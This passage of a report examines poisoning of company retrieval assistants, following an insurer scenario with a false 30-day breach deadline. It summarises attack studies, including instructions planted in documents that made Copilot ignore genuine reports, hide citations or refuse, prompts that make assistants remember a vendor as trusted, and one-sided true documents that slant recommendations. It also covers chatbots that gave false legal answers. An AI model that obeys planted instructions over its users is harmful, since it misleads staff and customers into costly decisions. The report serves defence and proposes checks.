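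In every design except debate, persuasive framing contributed more than better retrieval. Korn describes the split as observational, so it does not prove what would happen if a defender removed either part, but it suggests that a company can't rely on better passage ranking alone. ToxicRAG's results are consistent with this. Its document ranked first for only 47% of the Natural Questions, compared with 90% for PoisonedRAG's, but it changed far more answers.

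The measured success rate also depends on how answers are scored. The CorruptRAG study reported 95% for this version of the attack on Natural Questions, while Korn measured 83.0%. Korn attributes the lower figure to a stricter rule, under which an answer that mentions the false claim only to reject it does not count as a successful attack. Korn's result would have been about 92% under the looser rule.

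### Differences between models

Korn tested one model, so the designs might rank differently on another. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is the broadest comparison, covering 13 attacks, 7 defences and 10 models from 2025 or earlier. Every model was vulnerable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted markedly better than the others, most of all when the attacker wanted a specific false answer. The researchers take this as a sign that developers can train models to withstand poisoned context.

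Some attacks also scored much lower in the benchmark than in their original tests. PoisonedRAG scored 62% on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 97% originally. Retrieval scores imply that the benchmark used about five poisoned texts per question, as the original test did, and the researchers think the change of model explains most of the drop. Phantom, an attack that relies on a trigger word, scored zero in their main tests.

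A newer model can be easier to mislead than an older one. *DenialRAG* (2026) tested five attacks that each used a single document, and found that all of them worked less well on frontier models than on cheaper ones. But its own attack succeeded for 52.3% of questions on GPT-4o, 69.3% on GPT-5.2 and 39.7% on GPT-5.5. A company would therefore need to repeat its tests each time it updates its assistant's model.

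Claude's advantage is less clear in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), which reports attack success rates of 46.7% for GPT-5.3, 60.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% for Llama 4. The attack needs two documents, one of which has no effect without the other, so these rates don't measure what a single document can do. The percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each model may have been tested on only 15 questions. If so, GPT-5.3 and Claude are two questions apart. Claude passed on less of the harmful content, though, with 6.7% of its responses breaking the study's safety criteria, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5.3. A model can accept a poisoned document as relevant and still decline to repeat the dangerous part, but it would not have that reason to leave out a false deadline.

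### From Wikipedia to a private index

Most of these results concern facts from Wikipedia or the public web, which models may have learned in training. If a poisoned passage names the wrong composer for a famous film theme, the model may remember the right one. Korn therefore expects attacks to look less successful in these tests than they would be on unfamiliar material. *DenialRAG* suggests that a text which explicitly contrasts the false answer with the correct one may help a stronger model check the claim against its memory.

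A model will not have learned the insurer's deadline for reporting water damage unless the insurer has published it or used it for fine-tuning. If newer models resist poisoned documents partly because of what they learned in training, they will lose some of that resistance when they answer from a private index. The studies do not show how much. A company could find out by running the same kind of test on its own rules in a copy of its index.

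Private indexes also tend to have fewer correct passages on each topic. In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of such passages by adding them to Natural Questions in two steps. The success rate of CorruptRAG's more fluent version fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%, while PoisonedRAG's fell from 62% to 11% and then to 3%. Much of CorruptRAG's decline happened during retrieval, where the correct passages displaced the poisoned ones and lowered their retrieval score from 0.95 to 0.40 and then to 0.17.

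A subject that many Wikipedia articles cover may resemble the expanded collections. The insurer's deadline appears on only one wiki page, so it is closer to the original collection, where the figure was 88%. Defences that take a vote across passages have little evidence to use when there is one correct passage and one false one. ToxicRAG's small index is similar, with little more than one correct passage per question, but nearly half of that index is poisoned, which is not true of any real company's.

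The experiments also leave the correct passages in place. Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a document but can't delete or modify any. An employee with edit rights to the insurer's wiki can change 30 days to 60, which replaces the correct passage with a false one. The page already ranks highly for the question, so the edit hardly affects retrieval, and there may be nothing else in the prompt to contradict it. In the closest experimental case, all five of PoisonedRAG's passages were poisoned, and success rates were 93–100%.

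Other differences make a company harder to attack. In the experiments, the attacker knows the exact question and writes the text for it, while real employees choose their own words. The different wording may give only limited protection. When Zou and colleagues had a model reword the questions before retrieval, the success rate of the five-text attack on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. In a similar test, the success rate of CorruptRAG, which uses one text, fell from 97% to 91%. Conversations offer more protection, as success rates in the benchmark were lower when the system rewrote each question using the preceding dialogue.

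Korn also found that questions with short factual answers, typically around 15 characters long, tended to be vulnerable in all four designs, while those with longer answers in several parts were more often resistant. The seven-character answer "30 days" falls into the first group. An explanation of how the insurer assesses a disputed claim would be harder to corrupt with one passage, because the false text would have to replace a whole procedure.

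If an insider edits the only page on a topic, P(R | I) and P(M | I, R) are probably both close to 1 in the basic design. If a customer's ticket contradicts the official wiki page, Korn's 49.3% for a plain false passage is a more sensible starting point. The figure could be lower if the prompt clearly labels the wiki page as official, or higher because the model did not learn the rule in training. None of these studies tested either case on a company's own documents.

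### From a false answer to a decision

Success rates don't measure what people do with the assistant's answer. Whether the claims handler acts on "60 days" depends on what she already knows, how much money is at stake and whether she opens the source. Staff tend to ask an assistant about rules they don't know, so they are least likely to notice a mistake on the questions they ask most.

In Korn's basic design, nearly all the failures were confident wrong answers. The assistant gave the right answer and pointed out the contradiction in only about 3–4% of cases, after correction for errors in the automatic scoring. In the agentic design, 63% of wrong answers repeated some of the attacker's language about outdated sources, compared with 34% in the basic design. A handler who remembers the old deadline may therefore read the attacker's claim that it is out of date, which is meant to overcome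 her doubts.

The formula covers one question, but a document can stay in the index for months. If each answer has a 24% chance of being false and ten handlers ask independently, the chance that at least one gets a false answer is 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94%. But asking the same index the same question tends to produce similar answers, so the true figure is between 24% and 94%. A low success rate per question therefore doesn't mean the insurer has a low chance of ever paying a claim by mistake.

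Software can also act on the answer without a person reading it. Zou and colleagues tested an agent that could only search, in several steps, and then answer. Their attack used five texts per question and succeeded for 52–72% of questions. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark used retrieved examples to decide how to carry out a task, and poisoned entries changed their behaviour with high success rates. If the insurer lets its assistant reject or approve late claims without human review, P(A | I, R, M) is close to 1, and the false deadline may go unnoticed until an audit.

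## False statements about rules and facts

Regulatory misinformation is a false answer about a duty that a statute, a regulator or a contract places on a company or its customer. It includes a wrong deadline for a customer to report water damage or for an insurer to report a data breach. A false sales figure may lead to a bad decision, but a false answer about a duty can put an insurer in breach of the law even when its staff follow the answer carefully.

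Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, sets out how organisations must report personal data breaches. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must notify the supervisory authority "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. According to GDPR.eu's copy of the article, processors, which are companies that handle data on a controller's behalf, must tell the controller without undue delay.

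An answer can get this rule wrong in its threshold, its deadline, what it permits or its scope:

| Error | What Article 33 requires | A false version |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Report unless a risk to people is unlikely | Report only if the breach affects more than 500 customers |
| Deadline | 72 hours, where feasible | 30 days |
| Permission | The company may send missing details later, in phases | The company may hold back the whole report until it has every detail |
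| Scope | The controller reports to the authority, and a processor reports to the controller | The insurer can leave the report to its IT supplier |

A wrong deadline usually comes to light because the company still files a report and the authority can see that it is late. With a wrong threshold, the company files no report, so the error may surface only in an inspection. An inspection can reveal it because the article, as reproduced by Advisera, requires controllers to document every breach, its effects and what they did about it.

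Errors of scope are the easiest to overlook because every number in the answer can be right. If the insurer handles data for another company and its assistant answers "72 hours", staff may wait three days before telling that company, although the law doesn't give data processors 72 hours.

### A memo that gives staff 30 days

Suppose a contractor at an insurer has leaked customer data and wants time to hide the evidence. He uploads a memo to the company's shared drive stating that staff must report data breaches within 30 days, although the legal limit is 72 hours.

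A claims handler realises that she has emailed 400 customers' medical reports to the wrong law firm. She asks the assistant how long the insurer has to report the breach, and it answers 30 days and cites the memo. She tells her manager, who schedules the report for the end of the month. The data protection officer knows the correct deadline, so he has never asked the assistant about it. He first hears of the breach on day 24, when the manager sends him a draft of the report.

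If the handler's discovery counts as the insurer's, the 72 hours ended on Thursday at 9 a.m. and the report is three weeks late. The insurer must explain the delay to the authority and, under Article 83 of the GDPR, risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though the authority may impose far less or nothing. For those weeks, the 400 customers have not known that a stranger has their medical reports. The insurer must also find out who else asked the question.

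The handler asked the question, but the manager made the decision without seeing the assistant's answer or its source. A warning on the handler's screen would therefore not have reached the manager. The error was easy to correct only until Thursday morning, so an annual audit that finds the memo is of little use here.

A model is less likely to accept this memo than a false deadline for water damage. The 72-hour rule appears on many public web pages, so the model has probably learned it in training, and the insurer's own data protection policy is likely to be in the index as well. But the rule may soon change, which makes a claim that it has already changed more believable. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises a European Commission proposal to extend the deadline to 96 hours and concentrate on higher-risk breaches. White's *EU member states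 finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that member states' governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, while the Parliament had yet to settle its own. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) pointed out that no obligation had changed by early November. Even without an attack, a colleague's summary of the proposal could therefore lead the assistant to answer "96 hours".

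### The experiment on Microsoft 365 Copilot

ConfusedPilot, the 2024 study of Copilot by RoyChowdhury and colleagues, tested a similar situation with sales figures from an invented clothing company. Alice, a regional manager, reports that jacket revenue rose by 25–65% in three regions and recommends expansion. Eve, a saleswoman, cannot change Alice's file, but she saves a report with the same layout on the shared drive. Her report gives much lower revenues, shows falls instead of rises, and recommends closing the region's sales operations. Bob, the sales director, then asks Copilot about jacket sales.

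When the attack relied on Eve's report alone, Copilot presented both reports, each with its figures, recommendation and a link. RoyChowdhury and colleagues call this a failed attack because Bob would probably suspect that one report was false, but they did not test how real readers react.

This looks better than Korn's finding that a plain false passage succeeded about half the time in the basic design, but the two results are hard to compare. Korn's questions had one short answer, while Bob's open question could be answered with a summary that included both reports. ConfusedPilot also gives only an example of the failed attack, not a rate.

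Eve then added instructions to her report:

| Purpose of the added instruction | Copilot's response | Time until the response changed |
|---|---|---|
| Make Copilot disregard other documents | Only Eve's report, with a link to it | 74–406 seconds |
| Also suppress the citation | Only Eve's version, with no link | 213–687 seconds |
| Also mark the content as confidential | A refusal to answer | 284–712 seconds |

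The instruction to disregard other documents worked at the beginning, middle or end of the report. Hiding the citation is harmful because, without a link, Bob can't see that a junior employee wrote the figures and may assume they came from Copilot itself.

The refusal covered Alice's genuine report as well as Eve's. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give two explanations that don't quite agree. They attribute the refusal to Copilot's content filter in one place and to the model in another, where they think the model treats everything in the prompt as confidential once one document carries that label. They tested a commercial product from the outside and could not see which component caused the refusal. This matters for a fix, because a developer can adjust a filter more easily than change how a model interprets a prompt.

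To measure the delays, the researchers kept asking Copilot the same question until the answer changed. They filled a SharePoint drive with 100 to 500 genuine documents on the topic, generated from HotpotQA, and added 1% or 10% as many malicious ones. The delay ranged from 74 seconds, with 100 genuine documents and one malicious one, to 712 seconds, with 500 genuine documents and 50 malicious ones. Once the instruction to disregard other documents was in place, hiding the citation or causing a refusal took 38 to 138 seconds. When Eve could open only half of 500 genuine documents, the basic version of the attack with five malicious documents took 587 seconds instead of 336.

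All of these delays are under twelve minutes, but Microsoft currently adds new files on shared sites to Copilot's index once a day. Microsoft may have changed the schedule since 2024, or Copilot may find new files by keyword before it has vectors for them. Either way, an insurer can't count on having a day to review a new memo before it affects an answer.

### Deleted files and saved answers

The researchers also deleted Eve's report and kept questioning Copilot, which went on using the report for about 42 seconds. When Eve removed the false text but kept the file, Copilot continued to use the text for about 74 seconds. It used genuine text for longer, about 164 seconds after the file was deleted and 183 seconds after the text was removed. The paper does not explain the difference. These brief delays also create a risk of leaks, since Copilot can still repeat confidential text that its owner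 has just removed.

In the printed example, Copilot's answer gives a dead link and names Alice as the author of Eve's report. It also leaves out Alice's real report, although Eve's version in this test contains no instruction to disregard it. The paper doesn't explain the omission. Several of its printed answers combine Alice's revenue figures with Eve's percentages, which could be Copilot's mistake or an error in the paper. These details don't change the main finding, but they make the examples weak evidence of Copilot's exact wording.

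Saved answers are a more practical danger than the 42-second window, which an attacker would need good timing to exploit. If Bob pastes Copilot's answer into a planning document, that document also enters the index, and Eve can delete her own. The false figures then appear under the name of a sales director who has no motive to lie. RoyChowdhury and colleagues report that such chains are possible and that they combined two of their attacks. They also found that Copilot could still write a new document from false text for about 39 seconds after someone removed the text from a file, but not after someone deleted the whole file.

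In the same way, the insurer's manager might add "report breaches within 30 days" to his team's checklist. If the company then deleted the contractor's memo, the checklist would remain as a source of the same wrong answer, and the company would have to find it separately.

The study shows that these attacks could work on a commercial product in 2024, but it gives no success rates. One of its five researchers, Mohit Tiwari, was also affiliated with a security company, Symmetry Systems. SecurityInfoWatch's *Symmetry Systems enhances Data+AI Security Suite with ConfusedPilot protection* (2024) reports that the company, whose chief executive mentored the students behind the study, began offering protection against the attack that October. This commercial interest is a reason to want an independent repeat, but not to dismiss the demonstrations. Neither the demonstrations, which were about sales,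 nor the larger experiments that measured success rates tested false legal deadlines in a company's own files.

### What Microsoft has changed since

Microsoft (2025) describes several layers of defence against indirect prompt injection, including Spotlighting and Prompt Shields. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions, either by putting random delimiters around the text, inserting a special character between its words, or encoding it. Prompt Shields is a classifier trained on known attacks, and Microsoft extended it with Spotlighting in 2025. RoyChowdhury and colleagues had already named Prompt Shields as a possible defence, but warned that even an accurate detector misses some attacks and blocks some harmless questions.

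Microsoft calls both measures probabilistic because they make an attack less likely to succeed but can't rule it out. It therefore adds deterministic measures, which block certain consequences whatever the model does. For example, they block images and links that would send data to an attacker. For actions such as sending an email, Microsoft relies on the user's approval.

These measures do little about the 30-day memo. A plain false statement contains no instruction for Prompt Shields to detect, and a manager who believes the memo will approve a late report. Microsoft says it treats a prompt injection as a vulnerability when it has a security impact, such as data exfiltration or unintended actions. An instruction that only makes Copilot prefer a false deadline might not qualify, though it could harm the insurer more than a small leak would.

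A newer feature addresses the problem more directly by letting administrators mark SharePoint sites as authoritative, so that Copilot gives their content priority. According to Microsoft's roadmap entry *SharePoint* (2026), the preview was due in May 2026 and general release in June. Microsoft's 2025 article doesn't mention ConfusedPilot. Giving official pages higher priority doesn't guarantee that Copilot will ignore a competing instruction. A company can check this by placing a harmless false document on a test site and asking Copilot about it.

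### Who is liable for a wrong answer

Companies have had to pay for false chatbot answers that nobody is known to have planted. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares because he needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after his grandmother died. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but it linked to an Air Canada web page that excluded applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

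In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made a false or misleading statement, and that they suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

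The link to the correct page didn't help the airline, because the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. An insurer whose assistant gives customers a false deadline can therefore expect little protection from a citation, even if it points to the correct page.

The decision does not mention poisoning. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so it is not known what caused the error or whether the chatbot used retrieval. If an attacker had planted the 90-day rule, the airline could have argued that it had taken reasonable care and was itself a victim. The tribunal did not have to consider that argument, whose success would probably depend on what the airline had done to prevent or detect the change.

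The ruling also carries limited weight. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called the ruling low-level and its analysis rather superficial. The ruling applies most naturally to the customer's deadline for water damage. With the 30-day memo, the insurer misleads its own staff, and its liability comes directly from the GDPR.

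New York City launched a chatbot on its website in October 2023 to guide business owners through local rules. When reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024, it wrongly told them that employers could legally take a cut of workers' tips, that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

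The mayor at the time, Eric Adams, admitted that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online, as Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reported. The city added a more prominent warning that told users to check answers through the links provided and not to treat them as legal advice (THE CITY, 2024). Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city took it down by 4 February 2026, nearly two years after the first reports.

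The chatbot's mistake about tips came after retrieval. It described the relevant information and then drew the opposite conclusion from it, according to Wilkins in *Fight City Hall*. Clean documents therefore don't guarantee a correct answer, and checking the documents alone would have missed this error. The case doesn't show how much harm followed, because the reporters asked the questions themselves and did not measure how many businesses acted on the answers, or how likely an attack is. It does show that an organisation may leave false legal answers online for a long time after it learns about them.

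### Asking questions with known answers

Poisoned documents can be relevant, fluent and plausible. *RAGSentinel* (2026) argues that a defence that examines only their wording therefore relies on material the attacker controls. A company can better check the assistant's answers about rules by comparing them with a source that the attacker can't edit.

In a known-answer test, the company periodically asks the assistant a question with a verified answer and checks whether the response has changed. The insurer might ask every morning how long it has to report a data breach. The expected answer is 72 hours, with the exception for breaches that are unlikely to put people at risk. Software should compare the meaning of the answers rather than their exact wording, since "three days" is also correct. Lu and colleagues scored their attack this way, by whether an answer adopted the false claim, even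 in different words.

Tests have to be frequent enough to detect a false answer before the rule's deadline. If the handler gets the false answer at a random time between weekly tests, the chance that the next test falls within 72 hours is 3/7, or 43%. With a test every 30 days, it is 10%. A daily test would expose the memo within 24 hours and leave at least two days to file the report, provided that the assistant also gives the tester the false answer and the insurer can trace who received it.

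The assistant may give the false answer to only some versions of the question. If the share of versions that produce it is p, and the results are independent, a test with n versions detects the problem with probability

$$
P(\text{detection})=1-(1-p)^n
$$

If one version of a question detects the memo 30% of the time, five versions would detect it 83% of the time if their results were independent. Similar questions tend to get similar answers, so the real gain is probably smaller. Wording that staff have used is more valuable than five small variations on one sentence.

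These tests cover only the questions on the list. In the PoisonedRAG experiment, targeting one question left the answers to almost all others unchanged, so a correct answer about water damage doesn't show that answers about data breaches are correct. The insurer can't test everything in 200,000 passages, but it can list the rules where a wrong answer would cost it the most.

The result can also depend on which account runs the test. If the contractor emails the memo to one handler, the memo enters only her index, and a test from another account will pass. The insurer should also keep the test questions and answers out of the knowledge base. Otherwise the assistant may retrieve the answers and pass the test while still misleading staff who word the question differently.

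### Comparing the answer with the law

Software can also check each answer before the handler sees it. It identifies the rule in question, fetches the official text, and compares the answer with that text. This works well for the 30-day memo because the answer and Article 33 contain different numbers. Unlike a known-answer test, this check can stop the first false answer.

The software must fetch the right version of the law. The British government's legislation site hosts a copy of Article 33 with a notice that it is the text the EU originally adopted and may lack later changes. If the deadline becomes 96 hours, a check against that copy would reject correct answers. The software must also check the assistant's conclusion, because a check of the citation alone would have passed New York's answer about tips.

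A number is much easier to compare than a threshold or a scope. For example, whether a misdirected email is unlikely to put anyone at risk depends on its content and recipient. Software that needs a language model to judge this can make the same mistakes as the assistant. In such cases, it is safest to show the legal text and refer the handler to the data protection officer.

A small change to the memo could defeat the check. If the memo gave staff 30 days to inform the compliance department and didn't mention the authority, it wouldn't contradict Article 33 on its face, since the law leaves internal deadlines to the company. But staff who took the full 30 days would make the insurer late in notifying the authority. A false deadline for water damage could also get past the check, because the real one appears only in the insurer's own contracts and not in any official text.

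### A register of approved rules

For internal rules, the company has to create the official text itself. A register of approved rules lists each important rule once, with the person responsible for it and the dates between which it applies. An entry for the breach deadline might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Notify the supervisory authority of a personal data breach |
| Limit | 72 hours after the insurer becomes aware of it |
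| Exception | A risk to people's rights and freedoms is unlikely |
| Applies to | The insurer as controller |
| Internal step | Tell the data protection officer immediately |
| Source | GDPR, Article 33(1) |
| Owner | Data protection officer |
| Applies from | 25 May 2018 |
| Next review | On adoption of the EU reform, or by 1 March 2027 |

When a question concerns a rule in the register, the software can take the answer from there and ignore the rest of the knowledge base. The 30-day memo then has no effect on the answer, however persuasive it is and whatever instructions it contains. The internal step also protects against the version of the memo about the compliance department. But the software has to recognise that the question concerns a rule in the register, and it may fail to if a handler asks what to do about "an email that went to the wrong place" without mentioning a breach.

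The dates keep legitimate rule changes from causing the same harm. If the EU adopts the 96-hour deadline, the owner can enter it in advance with its starting date, and the assistant will continue to give 72 hours until then. Someone must keep every entry up to date. A neglected register is worse than none, because the assistant will present outdated rules as approved.

Microsoft's authoritative sites offer part of this. Administrators can mark up to 100 sites, whose content can carry a label that identifies it as coming from the organisation. Microsoft advises them to review the list regularly. The marking applies to whole sites, not individual pages or rules, so a false memo on a marked site would gain the same priority as the official policy. Changes can take up to 72 hours to appear, which is as long as the insurer has to report a breach. If an insurer marks its compliance site only after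 finding the memo, the change may come too late for the handler's case.

### Showing the reader a conflict

An assistant can also show the handler both the memo and the data protection policy, with their authors and dates, so she can see that they conflict. Copilot did this with Eve's report before she added instructions. The handler would then probably call the data protection officer, and the insurer would have its three days.

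Models don't reliably point out contradictions between documents unprompted. The assistant in Korn's basic design rarely mentioned a contradiction, and in ConfusedPilot a single added instruction hid the true report. Software outside the model should therefore build the list of sources from the retriever's own record. The memo can still influence what the model writes, but it can't remove the policy from that list.

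The handler still sees no conflict if the retriever returns only the memo, or if an insider has edited the policy itself. If an insider has edited the policy, the software could compare the page with an earlier version and show that someone changed "72 hours" to "30 days" last week. Warnings could also become too frequent, because a large company's files contain many harmless disagreements between old and new documents. The insurer could show warnings only for rules in its register, where conflicts are rare enough to deserve attention.

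The insurer has to resolve the conflict before the assistant answers a customer. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt even though the chatbot had linked to the correct rule.

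## One-sided and withheld answers

Checking an answer against the law or a register of approved rules can catch only false statements. An assistant can also lead staff to a bad decision with statements that are all true, or by declining to answer.

In one example, an employee who favours repair firm B writes a wiki page of eight genuine complaints about its rival, firm A. Last year firm A did 2,000 water-damage jobs for the insurer and received 40 complaints, while firm B did 200 jobs and received 10. When a procurement manager asks which firm is more reliable, the assistant retrieves the page, reports late arrivals and a flooded kitchen, and suggests firm B. It does not mention the complaint rates, which were 2% for firm A and 5% for firm B.

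### Stance, selection and omission

A text's stance is whether it is for or against something, or neither. The manager asked for a recommendation, so a useful answer will favour one firm. But the answer's stance counts as damage if someone planted a document to produce it and the insurer's other records would have led to a different stance.

Selection means choosing which true facts to include. An assistant that reads five passages out of 200,000 has to select, and so does an employee who writes a one-page summary. An honest writer selects by a rule that applies to both firms, such as including every complaint from the past year that cost the insurer more than €1,000. The employee who favours firm B looked only for complaints about firm A.

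Omission means leaving out a fact that bears on the question. Leaving out the number of jobs is an omission because including it would reverse the ranking, whereas leaving out the address of firm A's head office is not. An investigator can ask whether adding the missing fact would change a sensible manager's choice.

People will still disagree about which facts matter. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, avoid part of that dispute by comparing the assistant's answer with the one it gave before the attack, so they don't have to define a neutral answer. They count a shift in any direction as bias. At the insurer, this comparison would show that the wiki page changed the recommendation, but not whether the employee wrote the page for that purpose.

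### Slanting an answer with true documents

The cleanest test of this kind of attack is *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026). It used 210 questions on 42 public controversies, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription. For each topic, the researchers added two to seven documents that argued for one side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and concluded that the sources supported every verifiable claim in them.

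The researchers scored each answer as +1 if it supported the proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral, and then took the average. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the model, the average moved further as the planted documents' share of the material on each topic grew:

| Average share of planted documents | Score when they argue for | Score when they argue against |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
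| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

A score of +0.373 means that, out of 209 usable answers, supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by 78. Without planted documents, the score was +0.043. Even at the highest share of planted documents, on average fewer than two of the five passages that reached the model were planted, so the attacker didn't have to fill the search results. Four models from other companies shifted in the same directions, though one of them, Gemma, barely shifted in response to opposing documents.

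The experiment's prompt probably made the models easier to sway, because it told them to use only the retrieved documents and never to call the evidence insufficient. An assistant allowed to say that it found only complaints about firm A might do better.

Wu and Saxena tested 452 open-ended questions against a collection of Wikipedia pages, adding one, five or ten passages per question. To measure stance without human raters, they took passages with different views on the same question and found the direction u in which their vectors differed most. The score of a passage d with vector E(d) is its position along that direction, and the bias is the change in the average score of the retrieved passages:

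$$
\text{PS}(d)=u\cdot E(d),\qquad B=\overline{\text{PS}}_{\text{after}}-\overline{\text{PS}}_{\text{before}}
$$

On 350 passages, these scores closely matched a language model's ratings of how strongly each passage supported or opposed its question (a rank correlation of 0.91). When the retrieved passages favored one side, the answers did too. This held for all three models tested, including GPT-4.1, even though the prompt asked them to think critically about the passages.

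Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, report a larger effect from a single short text per question. Their attack raised the share of answers with a negative tone from 6% to 60% in a small model, Qwen3-8B, while two older attacks reached 10% at most. However, the planted text did not have to be true, and a sentiment classifier scored the answers, so one that recommends a vaccine while describing the disease in grim terms could count as negative. The result is therefore better evidence that one text can easily make an answer more negative than that true facts alone can do so.

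An attacker may not have to write any new arguments. The attack in *FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds text to documents that already express the desired opinion, so that the retriever ranks them higher. In the study, the polarity of the answers shifted by an average of 50%. At the insurer, someone could get a similar result by making an old complaints file rank above the job statistics.

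### Effects on readers

Three of these research projects also measured people's opinions. Chen and colleagues report a shift of about 20% in users' views. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-FlipRAG*, give more detail about a similar attack, which edits a few documents to influence many related questions at once. Fifty-four students, in two equal groups, each held three rounds of questions and answers per topic with an assistant and then rated their own views from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour):

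| Question | Direction of the attack | Clean assistant | Poisoned assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should people become vegetarian? | For | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Should humans colonise space? | Against | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The study reports opinion shifts of more than 16%. These are differences between two groups of 27 people whose views the researchers rated only after the conversations, so some of the gap could have existed beforehand.

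The attack changed the assistant's own answers less than one might think from the headline figure. On a scale from 0 to 2, their stance moved by an average of about 0.49 under attack, but it also moved by about 0.24 without an attack, because models don't give the same answer every time. The attack therefore added about 0.25.

*DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study from largely the same team, did measure opinions beforehand. The researchers planted ten documents per topic, spread over neighbouring subjects. To make people doubt firm A, an attacker would write about drying times, subcontractors and guarantees, and might never address which firm is better. The test covered 40 topics and 5,843 questions. With the most vulnerable retriever, the answers to 27–33% of the questions moved in the intended direction, compared with 15% at most for older attacks. With a stronger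 retriever, the figure was 12–14%. The models were small and had been modified to stop them refusing requests, so a commercial assistant might react differently.

Eighty-one students took part in the user study, which asked about Joe Biden and LeBron James. In the group that used the poisoned assistant, 52% moved towards the attacker's position, and the average shift was about 23%. The researchers asked another group to look for signs of manipulation in the same assistant's answers. Only 22% identified the real target when the topic was Biden, and 7% when it was James.

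Gong and colleagues are only partly right to take this as evidence of good camouflage. On the first topic, another 52% suspected manipulation but named the wrong target, so about three-quarters suspected it in total. No participants looked for manipulation in a clean assistant, so it is unclear how many would have been suspicious anyway. An employee's complaint about a slanted answer may therefore be justified even when the employee blames the wrong supplier.

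None of the participants had to spend money based on what they read. A procurement manager can usually also consult quotations and colleagues, but she may know less about two repair firms than students know about LeBron James.

### Recommendations that companies already plant

Businesses have begun to try something similar on real assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on web links it found in email traffic over 60 days. The links contained 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law. Typically, a company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. Clicking it opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

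Every case involved a real business, including one that sold security products. Free software makes such buttons easy to add. In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier compares the practice to search-engine optimisation and expects it to become big business.

The route differs from that of a poisoned internal document:

| | Planted memory | Poisoned internal document |
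|---|---|---|
| How it gets in | An employee clicks a link | Someone adds or edits a document that the company indexes |
| Where it stays | In the saved memories of that employee's assistant | In the knowledge base |
| Whose answers it can change | That employee's | Those of everyone whose search can return the document |
| When it has an effect | Potentially in any later conversation | When the retriever selects it |
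| How to remove it | Delete the saved memory | Correct or delete the document |

Microsoft counted attempts and found that their effect varied by assistant and over time. Its report describes a hypothetical finance chief who signs a contract worth millions after such a click. The finding shows that ordinary companies will use hidden instructions to influence what assistants recommend. It doesn't show that any of them has placed a document in a customer's knowledge base, though a supplier could do so if the insurer indexes its brochures and emails.

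The two routes can also be combined. According to Microsoft, instructions hidden in a document or email can make an assistant write to its memory when it processes the text. Deleting the supplier's brochure from the index would then leave the memory in place.

### Refusing to answer

A refusal can also mislead without containing a false sentence. Someone could plant text that makes the assistant decline every question about firm B's complaints, much as a confidentiality label made Copilot refuse in the ConfusedPilot tests. The manager may take this for a normal restriction, because company assistants rightly refuse to reveal salaries or discuss open lawsuits. A legitimate refusal follows a rule that the insurer has set and that someone on the staff can identify.

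The manager can easily work around a refusal to compare any suppliers, but a refusal that covers only firm B can do more damage. If the assistant lists complaints about firm A and then declines to discuss those about firm B, she gets a comparison that is slanted against firm A but looks merely cautious.

Refusals can also distort measurements of slant. If researchers counted refusals as neutral answers, an assistant that refused more often would appear more balanced. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude refusals and blocked answers from their score and report them separately. In their comparison of models, these made up as many as 18 of 210 answers for Gemma and at most five for each of the other models. The insurer could keep a similar count for a list of questions its assistant should answer. When the assistant refuses even though the retriever returned relevant passages, someone should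 read those passages.

### Why fact-checking misses the slant

The case against relying on fact-checkers runs as follows:

1. A fact-checker compares one claim at a time with a trusted reference.
2. Every claim in the one-sided document is true.
3. The fact-checker will therefore accept all of them.
4. The harm comes from which claims appear and which are missing, so no single claim contains it.
5. Even a perfect fact-checker would therefore miss the harm.

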